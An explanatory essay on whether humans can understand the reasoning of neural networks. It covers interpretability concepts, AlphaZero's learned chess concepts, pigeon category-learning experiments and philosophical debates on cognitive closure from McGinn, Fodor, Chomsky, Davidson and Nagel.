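# Whether humans can understand the reasoning of machines, and where explanation runs out

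## What it means for a machine's reasoning to be beyond human understanding

Modern artificial intelligence systems develop their own methods for solving problems during training, rather than following methods written by engineers. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. Some people expect better tools to close most of the gap. Others think part of it will remain permanently because machines will reason with ideas that a human mind cannot hold. This second claim is hard to assess as stated because "beyond human understanding" can refer to several quite different problems.

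### Neural networks and their activations

Nearly all the systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. The input (a sentence, a picture, a chess position) becomes a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the one before. To get each new number, the layer multiplies the old numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Networks differ in that last step, but this rule is common.

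If a unit receives the numbers 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −4, its total is 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2, and it passes 2 to the next layer. If it receives 1 and 3 instead, the total is −10 and it passes on 0. The unit therefore responds when the first number is more than twice the second, a rule anyone can understand.

The network's activations are the numbers its layers compute. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. During training, the network runs on many examples, and an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. No person picks any of the weights, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built.

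Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, rerun the calculation as often as they like, and change any number in the middle of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the position of a physicist who knows all the particles and forces in the universe and can move each atom at will. They explain what is still missing with three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level is the goal of the computation and why the strategy suits it. The middle level is the algorithm and the representations it works on, and the bottom level is the physical implementation, which here is a lot of multiplication on computer chips. People know almost everything about the bottom level of a neural network and often very little about the other two. Someone who asks why a network preferred one chess move to another could get a complete printout of many millions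 of simple sums and still not find out whether the move had anything to do with the safety of the king.

### Concepts, and what humans and machines share

"The safety of the king" is a concept, but the printout contains only numbers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge if it helps with some task, and a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds. Barez and colleagues also require that a concept be recognisable as the same thing across contexts. They say it need not have a description that comes naturally to people, so a machine can have concepts that humans lack.

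Inside a network, researchers usually model a concept as a direction. Think of the activations at one layer as the coordinates of a point, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A concept is then a vector *v* in that space, and the sum

*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ,

where *z* is the list of activations, measures how strongly the concept is present for the current input. Looking at single units seldom works as well, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Schut and colleagues admit that the assumption is a strong one, though they find a surprising amount of support for it. Barez and colleagues point to counterexamples and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

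Schut and colleagues then draw two overlapping circles. H stands for what humans represent, meaning their concepts and knowledge and the abilities that rest on them, and M stands for the same on the machine's side. This gives three regions:

- M∩H, the shared part. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, turns out to have a good deal here. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read off its activations, although it never saw a human game.
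- H−M, the human-only part. A network that receives nothing but board positions has no use for the idea of a nervous opponent.
- M−H, the machine-only part. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. It took Lee and the commentators by surprise.

Superhuman play alone does not show that the machine-only part contains anything. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of such play: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at long division but uses no concepts that a schoolchild lacks. Human knowledge, H, can also grow. Players have discussed move 37 ever since the game, so it is a poor example of something humans cannot learn.

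Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as machine-only concepts that matter causally to the model's computation and are fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. People can come to understand other machine-only concepts with some effort, or with a good translation or explanation, but not alien ones. Nobody knows whether alien concepts exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what matters in a network's behaviour, a view they call explanatory optimism.

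If even one person learns a concept, then humans can understand it, but a thousand people failing to learn it doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding, because it may be that nobody has found the right explanation yet.

Other writers use "alien" more loosely. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these uses. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI speaks of an "alien mind", meaning a system whose origin and mix of abilities differ from those of people. Artiles and colleagues write of an "alien" space of science, meaning research directions that make sense but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Other scientists can follow such an idea once somebody states it.

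Pierucci and colleagues themselves write about something closer to the strict sense, namely distinctions that a language model uses and for which humans have no adequate concept. In their diagram, unlike the one above, H lies wholly inside M, because H contains only the model's representations that people can interpret. The rest of M is the "xeno" region. They do not make clear whether people could acquire the missing concepts, so the region falls somewhere between machine-only and alien. They treat whether trained models have anything in this region as an empirical question.

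### Opaque, ineffable, incomprehensible

People who say that nobody can understand a machine's reasoning may have any of three things in mind.

People who say a machine's reasoning is beyond human understanding may mean that it is opaque, so that nobody can currently see or trace it. For example, a chess program shows an evaluation of +1.3, meaning that White is better by a little more than a pawn, without showing why. The reason may be simple, such as a black bishop shut in behind its own pawns, but the player has no way to see it. A better tool might reveal it.

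People who say that a machine's reasoning is beyond human understanding may mean that it is ineffable, so that nobody can put it into words. People can still learn ineffable knowledge through examples. A chess master glances at a position and feels that the knight belongs on the other side of the board. If asked for a rule, she gives one with so many exceptions that it is useless. But a pupil who goes through fifty similar positions with her begins to feel it too. Schut and colleagues similarly found the concepts they took from AlphaZero hard to label without oversimplifying, and they taught them through example positions instead.

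People who say a machine's reasoning is beyond human understanding may instead mean that it is incomprehensible, so that a person cannot grasp it even when it is laid out in full. Chess endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, are good candidates. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position in which White is ahead in material and has a pawn a couple of squares from promotion. White can win, but needs at least 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position. Nothing in a tablebase is hidden, and each move is easy to play, but White needs an answer to everything Black might do. If Black has just two sensible replies at each turn, there are 4,096 lines to consider after twelve moves and more than a million after twenty (fewer in practice, since different lines can reach the same position).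 A person can check any step and still not understand why the whole solution works.

Even here "incomprehensible" is a provisional verdict, because somebody may yet find a plan in ordinary chess terms that covers most of the lines.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine researchers who know where in a model a representation occurs, can measure when it is active and know what happens when they alter it, but still cannot say what it represents. The representation might be ineffable or incomprehensible, or it might only need someone to coin a word for it. This case differs from the opacity people more often report, where nobody knows why a network gave a certain answer. Opacity alone is not evidence that humans could not understand the reason.

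### Tests of understanding

None of this can go very far while "understanding" means a feeling of having understood. Researchers have proposed tests that a person can fail.

One is prediction. Show people an explanation of a model, then ask them what the model will do on inputs they have not seen. Barez and colleagues score the explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

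If people correctly predict what a machine will do 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with an explanation, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The unaided score is subtracted because people can predict much of what a sensible machine will do from common sense alone. The test is still imperfect, because a person who has watched a program for years may predict its behavior without any idea of what produces it.

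Another test is whether a person does a task better when given the machine's concept. Schut and colleagues include this in their working definition, which requires that a concept transfer to another agent and help that agent solve a task. Chess suits this test because a strong program can grade the answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that direct checking becomes difficult when the knowledge is beyond what any human can judge.

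A person who claims to know what some part of a network does can also test the claim by changing that part and checking whether the behaviour changes as the part's name implies. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a part is by disabling it and subtracting from one the share of the original performance that survives. If a network finds the right move in 90 of 100 positions of some type, but in only 30 with the part disabled, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. They would also check whether the part alone is enough to sustain the behaviour, and whether disabling it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Understanding, though, also requires that the name help explain the behaviour. The researchers imagined by Pierucci and colleagues could switch their mystery representation on and off with reliable effects, but they would have only control over it, not an understanding of it.

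A person might pass any one of these tests for the wrong reason, but passing all of them that way is much harder. The score required should depend on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much finer one. People who claim that a network is beyond understanding should specify the level of precision they mean, but they rarely do.

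### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can predict a machine's answers correctly and still be wrong about how the machine reaches them. Suppose two pupils add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and both get 5,050. One adds them in order, while the other groups them into 50 pairs that each make 101. Saying that a pupil paired the numbers fits both answers but is true of only one pupil. Their working would show the difference, since the pupil who adds in order has a subtotal of 55 after the first ten numbers and the other never does. Giving them an irregular list would also show it, because the pairing trick would fail but adding in order would still work.

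Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction for neural networks. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values, layer by layer, closely match the model's activations over some range of inputs. "Faithful" on its own usually means the second, more demanding kind. A merely plausible explanation sounds right and may even predict the output, but it describes steps the model didn't take.

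People can't tell whether an explanation matches a machine's actual reasoning by how convincing it is. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often show that their explanations are understandable and informative to people but give less attention to whether they match the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Similarly, a chess commentator who credits a program's move to "pressure on the centre" may convince the audience even if the program computed something else.

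### Where an explanation can fail

An explanation can fail at several points between the network and the person. Human minds may be unable to form certain concepts, much as pigeons are said to be unable to understand chess. Or a person may be able to follow every step but find the whole too long to take in. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) notes that even an explanation that is simple compared with the original model may not be simple enough for people to accept.

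The machine may also rely on concepts that people do not have yet. *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and treats interpretability as a communication problem that calls for new words. People have to find a concept before they can explain it, and the tools for reading activations may catch only part of what the network computes. If the model supplies the explanation, its words may not match what the network did. Even an accurate explanation in familiar words may not make a learner better at the task. When people cannot understand any explanation but the machine's answer seems right, they have to decide whether to rely on it.

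## The comparison with a pigeon and chess

People who expect some machine reasoning to stay closed to humans often argue from a comparison with animals. Nobody can explain chess to a pigeon, and an advanced AI may be as far above people as people are above pigeons. Written out as an argument, this is:

1. A pigeon cannot grasp chess, however well anyone explains it.
2. The gap between an advanced AI and a human may be as large as the gap between a human and a pigeon.
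3. So humans may be unable to grasp some of the AI's reasoning, however well anyone explains it.

The conclusion also assumes, though people rarely say so, that the pigeon fails because of the size of the gap, and so a gap of the same size would stop anyone. But the pigeon might fail for another reason, such as having no language, and that limit doesn't apply to a human who asks an AI for an explanation.

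### Versions with other animals, children and ancient people

The pigeon version is a common example with no known author. The closest published version is in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), which rejects the argument that since dogs and pigs will never understand prime numbers or the rules of chess, human brains must have similar blind spots. The pigeon example is unrelated to the joke that debating some people is like playing chess with a pigeon, which Britain's *Playing Chess with Pigeons?* credits to an Amazon reviewer complaining about creationists.

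In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky says that rats cannot run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. *Cognitive Capacity*, an essay about a Chomsky interview, describes a maze in which the rat has to turn right at every prime-numbered branch, from the second to the ninety-seventh. This is a fairer test than chess because the trainer doesn't need words. But there are only 25 primes up to 97, so a rat with a very good memory could learn the turns by heart without the concept. To tell the difference, the trainer would have to extend the maze and see whether the rat turned right at branches 101 and 103. A person given no explanation might well fail too.

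In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans might never understand how the brain produces consciousness, and compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. He calls this kind of limit cognitive closure, meaning that a type of mind cannot form the concept it would need. The limits differ between species. A monkey may be able to grasp concepts that a rat can't, and humans may be able to grasp concepts that a monkey can't, presumably including that of an electron.

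*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the comparison with children to AI. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, and they may tell a younger child about a stork. When the gap in understanding is this large, adults can only simplify drastically or say something simple and false. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and an adult is similar or larger, so that even the smartest human would be unable to understand some of its decisions.

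The five-year-old who hears about the seed and the egg can study genetics fifteen years later, though, so the example shows an explanation failing at a certain age rather than a concept that a kind of mind can never understand. A temporary failure still matters in practice, since an AI might make important decisions while people understand its reasoning only as well as a young child understands reproduction.

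An example in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (Del Rivo, 2024) has a similar problem. A modern physicist arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and tries to explain how they work. The people of 500 had the same kind of brain as the physicist but lacked centuries of physics, which a patient teacher could supply, at least to the young. The example does fit Del Rivo's loose use of "alien" to mean concepts more advanced than ours.

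Only the animal versions, then, bear on concepts that humans could never grasp. *Can something be literally impossible to understand?* gives one of the more careful ones, about a cat and a puzzle. Cats have no hands, so the puzzle must be one they could physically solve, by pressing big buttons or pushing blocks around. If the cat still fails at something a human finds trivial, its body doesn't explain the failure. The same correction applies to the pigeon, which could peck at squares on a screen instead of lifting the pieces.

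### What pigeons can learn

Pigeons are much better at learning categories than the comparison suggests. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland showed pigeons colour photographs and gave them food for pecking at the ones with people in them. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned this quickly and well. They even recognised people who were partly hidden (Crair 2025, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*). They could also sort photographs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the training set.

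The pigeons might still have relied on things that often appear alongside people, such as buildings or lawns. In a later experiment, pigeons could also tell apart pairs of pictures that were identical except that one contained a human figure.

Pigeons have also learned to pick out flowers, cars, trees, chairs, cats and dogs, as Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) note. Watanabe and colleagues (1995) taught them to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. Scarf and colleagues (2011) tested pigeons on ordering pictures by number, and Levenson and colleagues (2015) tested them on images of breast tissue.

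Symmetry is a more abstract property, since two symmetrical patterns may have no shape in common. *Symmetry recognition by pigeons* describes training three birds on 24 symmetrical and 24 asymmetrical patterns until they were right 80% of the time. This proves little by itself, because pigeons can easily memorize 48 patterns. The experimenters then showed the birds new patterns and gave no food for any answer. The birds chose the symmetrical pattern in 66 of 84 tests, where guessing would give about 42.

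Researchers disagree about what the birds have learned in such experiments. Zentall (2008) concludes that animals can acquire a wide variety of concepts, probably by processes similar to those in humans. Cook and colleagues think that pigeons probably reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* warns that most animal studies use only two categories, and that an animal can solve such a task with shortcuts that would fail if it had to choose among more.

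A pigeon that sorts new photographs correctly has learned something it can reuse, and so has a concept of some kind. That concept could be closer to "patch of skin colour above a patch of clothing" than to the human concept of a person, since both concepts give the same answer for most photographs.

### Learning by association, in pigeons and machines

Researchers at the University of Iowa have modelled the way pigeons learn categories as association, the gradual linking of features to rewards. In a simple model of this kind, each feature of a picture has a weight, and the bird's expectation of food is the sum of the weights of the features it sees. After each picture, the weight of every feature in it changes by the rule

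new weight = old weight + *a* × (food received − food expected),

where *a* is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose *a* is 0.2, and a pigeon starts with a weight of 0 for both "skin-coloured patch" and "green background". It sees a photograph of a person on a lawn, pecks, and gets one unit of food. It expected none, so both weights rise to 0.2. Next it sees a photograph of an empty lawn, pecks, and gets nothing. It expected 0.2, so the weight for the green background falls to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the weight for the skin-coloured patch stays at 0.2. After many photographs the patch has nearly all the weight, though nobody has told the pigeon what a person is.

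This rule is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, on a very small scale. Crair describes how the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto used ideas from experiments on animal learning to develop reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to reward. In 2017 DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. The program received +1 for each game of Go it won and −1 for each it lost, and after 40 days it played better than any human.

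This makes the pigeon an odd choice for the comparison. A machine that plays a game at a superhuman level may have learned it in a way closer to how a pigeon learns than to how a person learns from a textbook. Learning by association therefore does not by itself rule out strong play, so the pigeon must fail at chess for some other reason.

### What chess needs that sorting pictures does not

A person who learns chess learns the rules separately from which moves are good. She knows that a bishop moves diagonally, and she can use that rule to find bad moves as well as good ones. A pigeon that gets food only for good moves has to learn both from the same reward. It gets no food if it pecks at a square the bishop cannot reach, and it also gets none if it makes a legal move that loses the bishop. A trainer could add a buzzer for illegal moves, but the bird would still have to work out the rules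 from thousands of buzzes. AlphaGo Zero did not have to learn the rules of Go, because its engineers wrote them into the program.

Chess also depends on positions that are not on the board yet. You can tell whether a photograph has a person in it by looking at the picture, but whether White should take a pawn with the queen depends on what Black can do next, which might be a rook move that gives checkmate. The player has to imagine the board after her own move, find the reply, and judge the result. Some of this can become recognition with practice, since a master sees many dangers at a glance, but a player who only recognises patterns will lose to one who also calculates. AlphaGo Zero tried out moves and replies before it chose.

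The distance to the goal is also a problem. If food comes only at checkmate and the game lasts forty moves, the bird can't tell which of its moves earned the food. Pigeons can learn sequences. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who made them a standard laboratory animal, taught them simple tunes on a four-key piano by rewarding one step after another. But a chess game, unlike a tune, changes with the opponent's moves. Machines get around the problem by playing an enormous number of games, so that good moves gradually stand out from bad ones that happened to be part of a win. A pigeon that played ten games a day for ten years would finish about 36,500 games. Crair writes of running the AI "pigeon" through millions more trials.

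Nobody needs an experiment to believe that a pigeon will not learn chess, but the reasons are of different kinds. Some concern how the bird represents a position, and others concern how it gets information. Its short life and slow rate of practice also limit how much it can learn.

### Having no words and having no concept

The premise that a pigeon cannot grasp chess "however well anyone explains it" assumes that chess can be explained to a pigeon. Nobody has ever explained anything to a pigeon, because explanation needs a language that both sides understand, and a trainer and a pigeon don't share one.

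A traveller who speaks no Finnish cannot follow an explanation of chess in Finnish, but she may still learn the game by watching people play. Her failure to follow the explanation is evidence only that she lacks the language, not that she is unable to form the concept of checkmate. A pigeon may lack both the language and the ability to form the concept, and we cannot tell from a failed explanation alone whether a listener lacks one or both.

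Training can help to distinguish a concept that an animal cannot form from one it has not yet learned. In 49 sessions with 80 pictures, each showing a closed curve and a dot, pigeons failed to learn to sort the pictures by whether the dot was inside the curve. They learned the task after the trainers coloured the inside of each curve bright red. The trainers then used a darker red, and finally a black that matched the background outside the curve. After that the birds could sort new curves and dots, though only to a limited degree, so their first failure was not enough to show that pigeons cannot form the concept "inside".

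The original failure was partly due to how the bird was taught, and may also have been partly due to the bird's own abilities. Better teaching raised the limit on what it could learn but did not remove it. To conclude that pigeons can never learn chess, we would need evidence that they fail under every kind of teaching anyone can devise, not just that they fail to follow an explanation.

A shared language does not guarantee understanding either. *Explaining to humans*, an essay on systems that explain neural networks, suggests that a teacher may be able to transfer data but that understanding "just has to happen", and sometimes doesn't. Unlike a pigeon, though, a student who fails to understand a proof can say which line lost her, and the teacher can try another way.

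### What humans can do about their limits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made language central to his reply to McGinn. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), he calls language the first and greatest of the technologies that have expanded what people can conceive. He grants that a bare human brain has limits and probably could not grasp even long division without pencil and paper, but people do not have to do all the work in their heads.

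Boudry and colleagues develop this by distinguishing bare brains from scaffolded brains, which have tools and other people to help them. Writing extends memory. Scientists can't model the climate in their heads, but they can with mathematics and computers. A group can also understand something that none of its members understands alone. For example, probably no single physicist knows every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson. McGinn's ladder compares a rat's brain with a monkey's and a monkey's with a human's, but a comparison of humans with AI would include libraries, computers and several thousand colleagues on the human side.

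A defender of the pigeon argument can answer that human tools are still human, because people invent them and have to read their results. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises the question of whether human mathematics is deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. If so, more mathematics might extend human thought a long way in some directions and not at all in others.

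One contributor to *Why do people think humans are stupid*, an online discussion, claims that a sufficiently motivated human with enough time and equipment can grasp anything. Another asks whether this holds for a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and at what score it becomes true. Anyone who says that humans have crossed a threshold that pigeons have not should be able to say what the threshold is. "Having language" is a better answer than any IQ score, since nearly all humans have it and no pigeon does, though it is unclear whether language is enough for every concept.

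Humans can also know that they are missing something. Dennett was unimpressed by the example of a monkey that cannot understand electrons, because the monkey cannot understand questions about electrons either and so "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". He asks McGinn for one example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. McGinn thinks this is possible, and that children are often in that position for a while. As permanent cases, he gives a man born blind, who cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and humans, who cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes these cases without arguing for them. Even if McGinn is right, they concern what an experience feels like, and knowing why a chess program moved its knight does not seem to require that kind of knowledge.

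The defender can also reply that a pigeon cannot see what it lacks, so if humans lacked some concepts, they might not see it either. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable, makes fun of the opposite attitude through Mr. Humman, a chess player who is sure that nobody is strictly better than anybody else among top-tier players like himself. Conitzer compares humans trying to align a superintelligence with ants trying to align humans, and points out that no human can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. We would therefore expect to have no such examples whether or not such options exist.

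The reply works against the argument from confidence, because if people would feel equally sure of their powers with or without a blind spot, feeling sure is no evidence that they have none. But it is no evidence that they have one either, so the reply does not support the defender's claim that closed concepts exist.

People can often tell when they don't understand a machine, whereas a pigeon that loses at chess does not know that it has lost. After AlphaGo's move 37, Go players knew which move they had to study. A concept that affects a machine's behaviour can show up as a string of wins or a prediction that nobody can explain, and people can investigate it from there. They could still miss a concept if the machine used it to reach answers that looked ordinary.

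### The size and kind of the gap

The premise about the gap treats intelligence as a single scale, like height. This is somewhat plausible for animals. Cantlon (2024) argues that humans differ from other primates across many kinds of thinking and memory, not through a single special ability. But the ranking of animals changes with the task. Chomsky notes that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans cannot match without instruments.

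AI systems fit a single scale even less well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that AI climbs from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Such a system might surpass us in the way a bee surpasses us at navigation, and the bee's skill doesn't show that navigation is beyond human understanding.

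Yampolskiy measures the gap by IQ and predicts a barrier for any concept that would require an IQ above 250, since no person has ever scored that high. IQ scores compare people with other people, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, with nobody there to compare against, so it is little help in judging how hard a machine's concepts would be to learn.

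No human can compete with the best chess programs. Yet *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superhuman chess program's understanding still mostly reflects the same general concepts as a human expert's. If that is right, a huge gap in ability can exist with only a small gap in concepts. Chess has fixed rules that people wrote, so other subjects may turn out differently.

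The argument therefore depends mostly on the unstated assumption that a large enough gap in ability produces concepts which no language, tool or teaching can bring across. The example of the pigeon cannot support this assumption, because a pigeon has no language and hardly any tools, so it differs from us in exactly the respects in dispute. Without separate support, the argument shows at most that closed concepts are possible. Dennett accepts that possibility for phenomena in general, but he thinks McGinn reached his verdict on consciousness too quickly.

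Evidence for the assumption would have to come from people trying to learn a particular concept. Researchers could choose a concept that has been shown to affect a machine's decisions and teach it to people with words, examples, long practice and any tools they wanted. They could also use the same examples to train a second machine that did not already have the concept. If the second machine went from 50% to 80% on new problems while the people stayed at 50% under every method, the examples would contain the concept, so something else would have to explain the people's failure. People might be unable to learn the concept, or nobody may yet have thought of the equivalent of colouring the inside of the curve red.

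## Whether the human mind has fixed limits

Several philosophers have argued, based on how minds form ideas, that human minds have permanent limits. They use animals only as illustrations. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees and argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. Most of these arguments are older than modern neural networks and concern nature, especially consciousness, so they may not all apply to a machine's concepts.

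### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Under McGinn's full definition of cognitive closure, a type of mind is closed to a property of the world or a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead to an understanding of it. A property can exist even if a mind is closed to it. Infrared light existed before anyone could detect it, and a property that no human can conceive of may still have effects.

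McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has sensed or felt. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that human minds work this way. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about humans, but that such a mind could exist. It could watch a kettle boil and wonder where the water went, but it could never form the idea of an invisible molecule, so things that ordinary physics explains would always puzzle it. Humans don't have that limit, but they must still form concepts by some process, and McGinn sees no guarantee that this process leads to an answer to every question they can ask.

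He then argues that consciousness is a real case:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains why brains are conscious. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. People cannot find P by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
3. They cannot find it by looking at the brain. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement in space seems to make the link to experience intelligible.
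4. They cannot infer it from what they see in the brain. People form theoretical concepts by extending what they have observed (a molecule is like a very small object), and observations of the brain only ever call for more physical properties.
5. So humans are closed to P.

The list of routes may be incomplete. McGinn notes that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection. He imagines a very different mind, perhaps God's, that thinks about brains the way we think about numbers and finds the problem easy. But humans already form some concepts that way, so they have at least one route that steps 2 to 4 do not rule out.

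McGinn also distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that only some types of mind cannot solve. He leaves open which kind consciousness is, but in either case he does not expect greater intelligence to help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. In the pigeon argument, by contrast, a large enough gap in intelligence closes concepts off. On McGinn's view, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still have no concepts that people could not grasp, if it formed its concepts in the same ways they do.

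Little of McGinn's argument about consciousness applies to a chess program. The difficulty he describes is how to connect experiences, which people know from the inside, to brains, which they know from the outside. Researchers can observe both a program's moves and the activations behind them from the outside, so a concept that explains the moves does not have to connect an inside view to an outside one.

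### Limits that come from the structure of a mind

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, defends the more general claim that human minds are epistemically bounded, meaning that there are significant limits on the beliefs they can consider. This claim does not depend on consciousness. The reasoning is that a person can accept an explanation only if she can consider it, and she can consider only what her concepts can express. The built-in structure of her mind limits which concepts she can acquire. If the true explanation needs a concept outside that range, she will never consider it, however much evidence she collects.

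One reply is that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm, and then ask a botanist. People can't sense radioactivity, but they can think about it with the help of a Geiger counter. If this counts as having the concept, the mind's built-in structure may set no fixed limit on the concepts people can have.

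But people can have a concept in this way and understand very little. Suppose a chess program labels some positions "type 7". A player who asks the program each time will always use the term correctly, and can even wonder whether tomorrow's game will reach a type 7 position, without knowing what those positions have in common.

A mind can be limited by more than a lack of concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits of syntax (presumably on how a mind can combine its concepts), abduction (coming up with a hypothesis worth testing) and implementation (such as too little memory). Some of these limits matter less when a machine has already found the answer. A person who would never have thought of a hypothesis may understand it easily once somebody states it, and paper and computers can make up for some lack of memory. A machine's explanation would still fail if it needed concepts that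 people could not form or combine.

Fodor is also pessimistic about explaining minds. He thinks some mental systems are modules, which are specialised, largely innate and fairly independent of the rest of the mind. Others, such as those we use to decide what to believe, are probably not modules. He says that researchers have made almost no progress on these, and that the modules may be the only systems they can seriously hope to understand. If he is right, a neural network could also be hard to understand because of how its parts depend on one another, even if it used only familiar concepts.

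Chomsky separates problems from mysteries. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) describes problems as questions that people have not yet solved but could in principle, and mysteries as questions that they could never solve. Chomsky drew the distinction more cautiously in the 1970s. He then called a question a problem if it was within reach of ideas that people understood moderately well, and a mystery if it was as obscure as when people first asked it. He said that this was partly a subjective judgement. Under the cautious version, a mystery can become a problem as soon as someone has a good idea, so calling a question a mystery does not mean that people can never answer it.

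Chomsky expects the human mind to have permanent limits because humans are organisms, and an organism's abilities come from its structure. A child can learn a language from scattered examples because her mind is ready to consider some grammars and not others. The structure that makes this easy will make other things hard or impossible. A mind without such structure would not have these limits, but it could not learn much either.

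The human mind could have fixed limits even though people can always say something new. Chomsky himself stresses that ordinary language is innovative without bounds, an observation he takes from Descartes. But an endless series can still leave things out, as when a machine that prints 2, 4, 6 and so on produces new numbers forever without printing 7.

Fodor and Chomsky give good reasons to think that human minds have some limits. Their arguments do not establish where the limits are, and so do not show that any machine's concepts lie beyond them.

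### Whether a wholly foreign way of thinking makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a completely foreign set of concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he assumes that a creature with a system of concepts has a language that expresses it. A system wholly unlike ours would then be expressed in a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate. Davidson argues that we have no idea what it would mean for those sentences to be true apart from translating them. For example, we explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. He concludes that the idea of a largely true but wholly untranslatable language makes no sense.

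Davidson also has a more practical argument. To interpret a stranger's speech, we have to assume that she believes mostly what we would believe in her place. If every attempt at translation fails, we lose our reason to think that her noises were speech. If only part of the translation fails, he thinks we can't clearly tell whether she has different concepts or has our concepts but different beliefs.

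Thomas Nagel replies in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and ask questions, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If everyone in the world were like this, Maxwell's equations would still be true. If one of these people took up philosophy and suggested that the world contained things none of them could ever understand, she would be right, even if a colleague used Davidson's argument to tell her that this made no sense.

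Nagel then argues that there could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the nine-year-olds'. Even if no such beings exist, there could be facts that only they would understand. We can talk about these facts in general, as part of everything there is, without having a concept for each one. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* calls his position radical realism. But McGinn, who thinks the problem of consciousness is inherently beyond us, notes that Nagel does not.

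Nagel's imagined people who never develop mentally past the age of nine have language, so they are a better comparison for humans and AI than pigeons are. They can ask an adult to explain again more slowly, but Nagel stipulates that they can never learn certain concepts. If such people are possible, having a language is not enough to make every concept learnable. But it is hard to establish that any real person could never learn a concept.

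The failure of understanding in the example is also only partial. Adults understand everything the nine-year-olds say, and the nine-year-olds understand much of what adults say. Even if Davidson is right that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense, there could still be individual concepts that people cannot learn.

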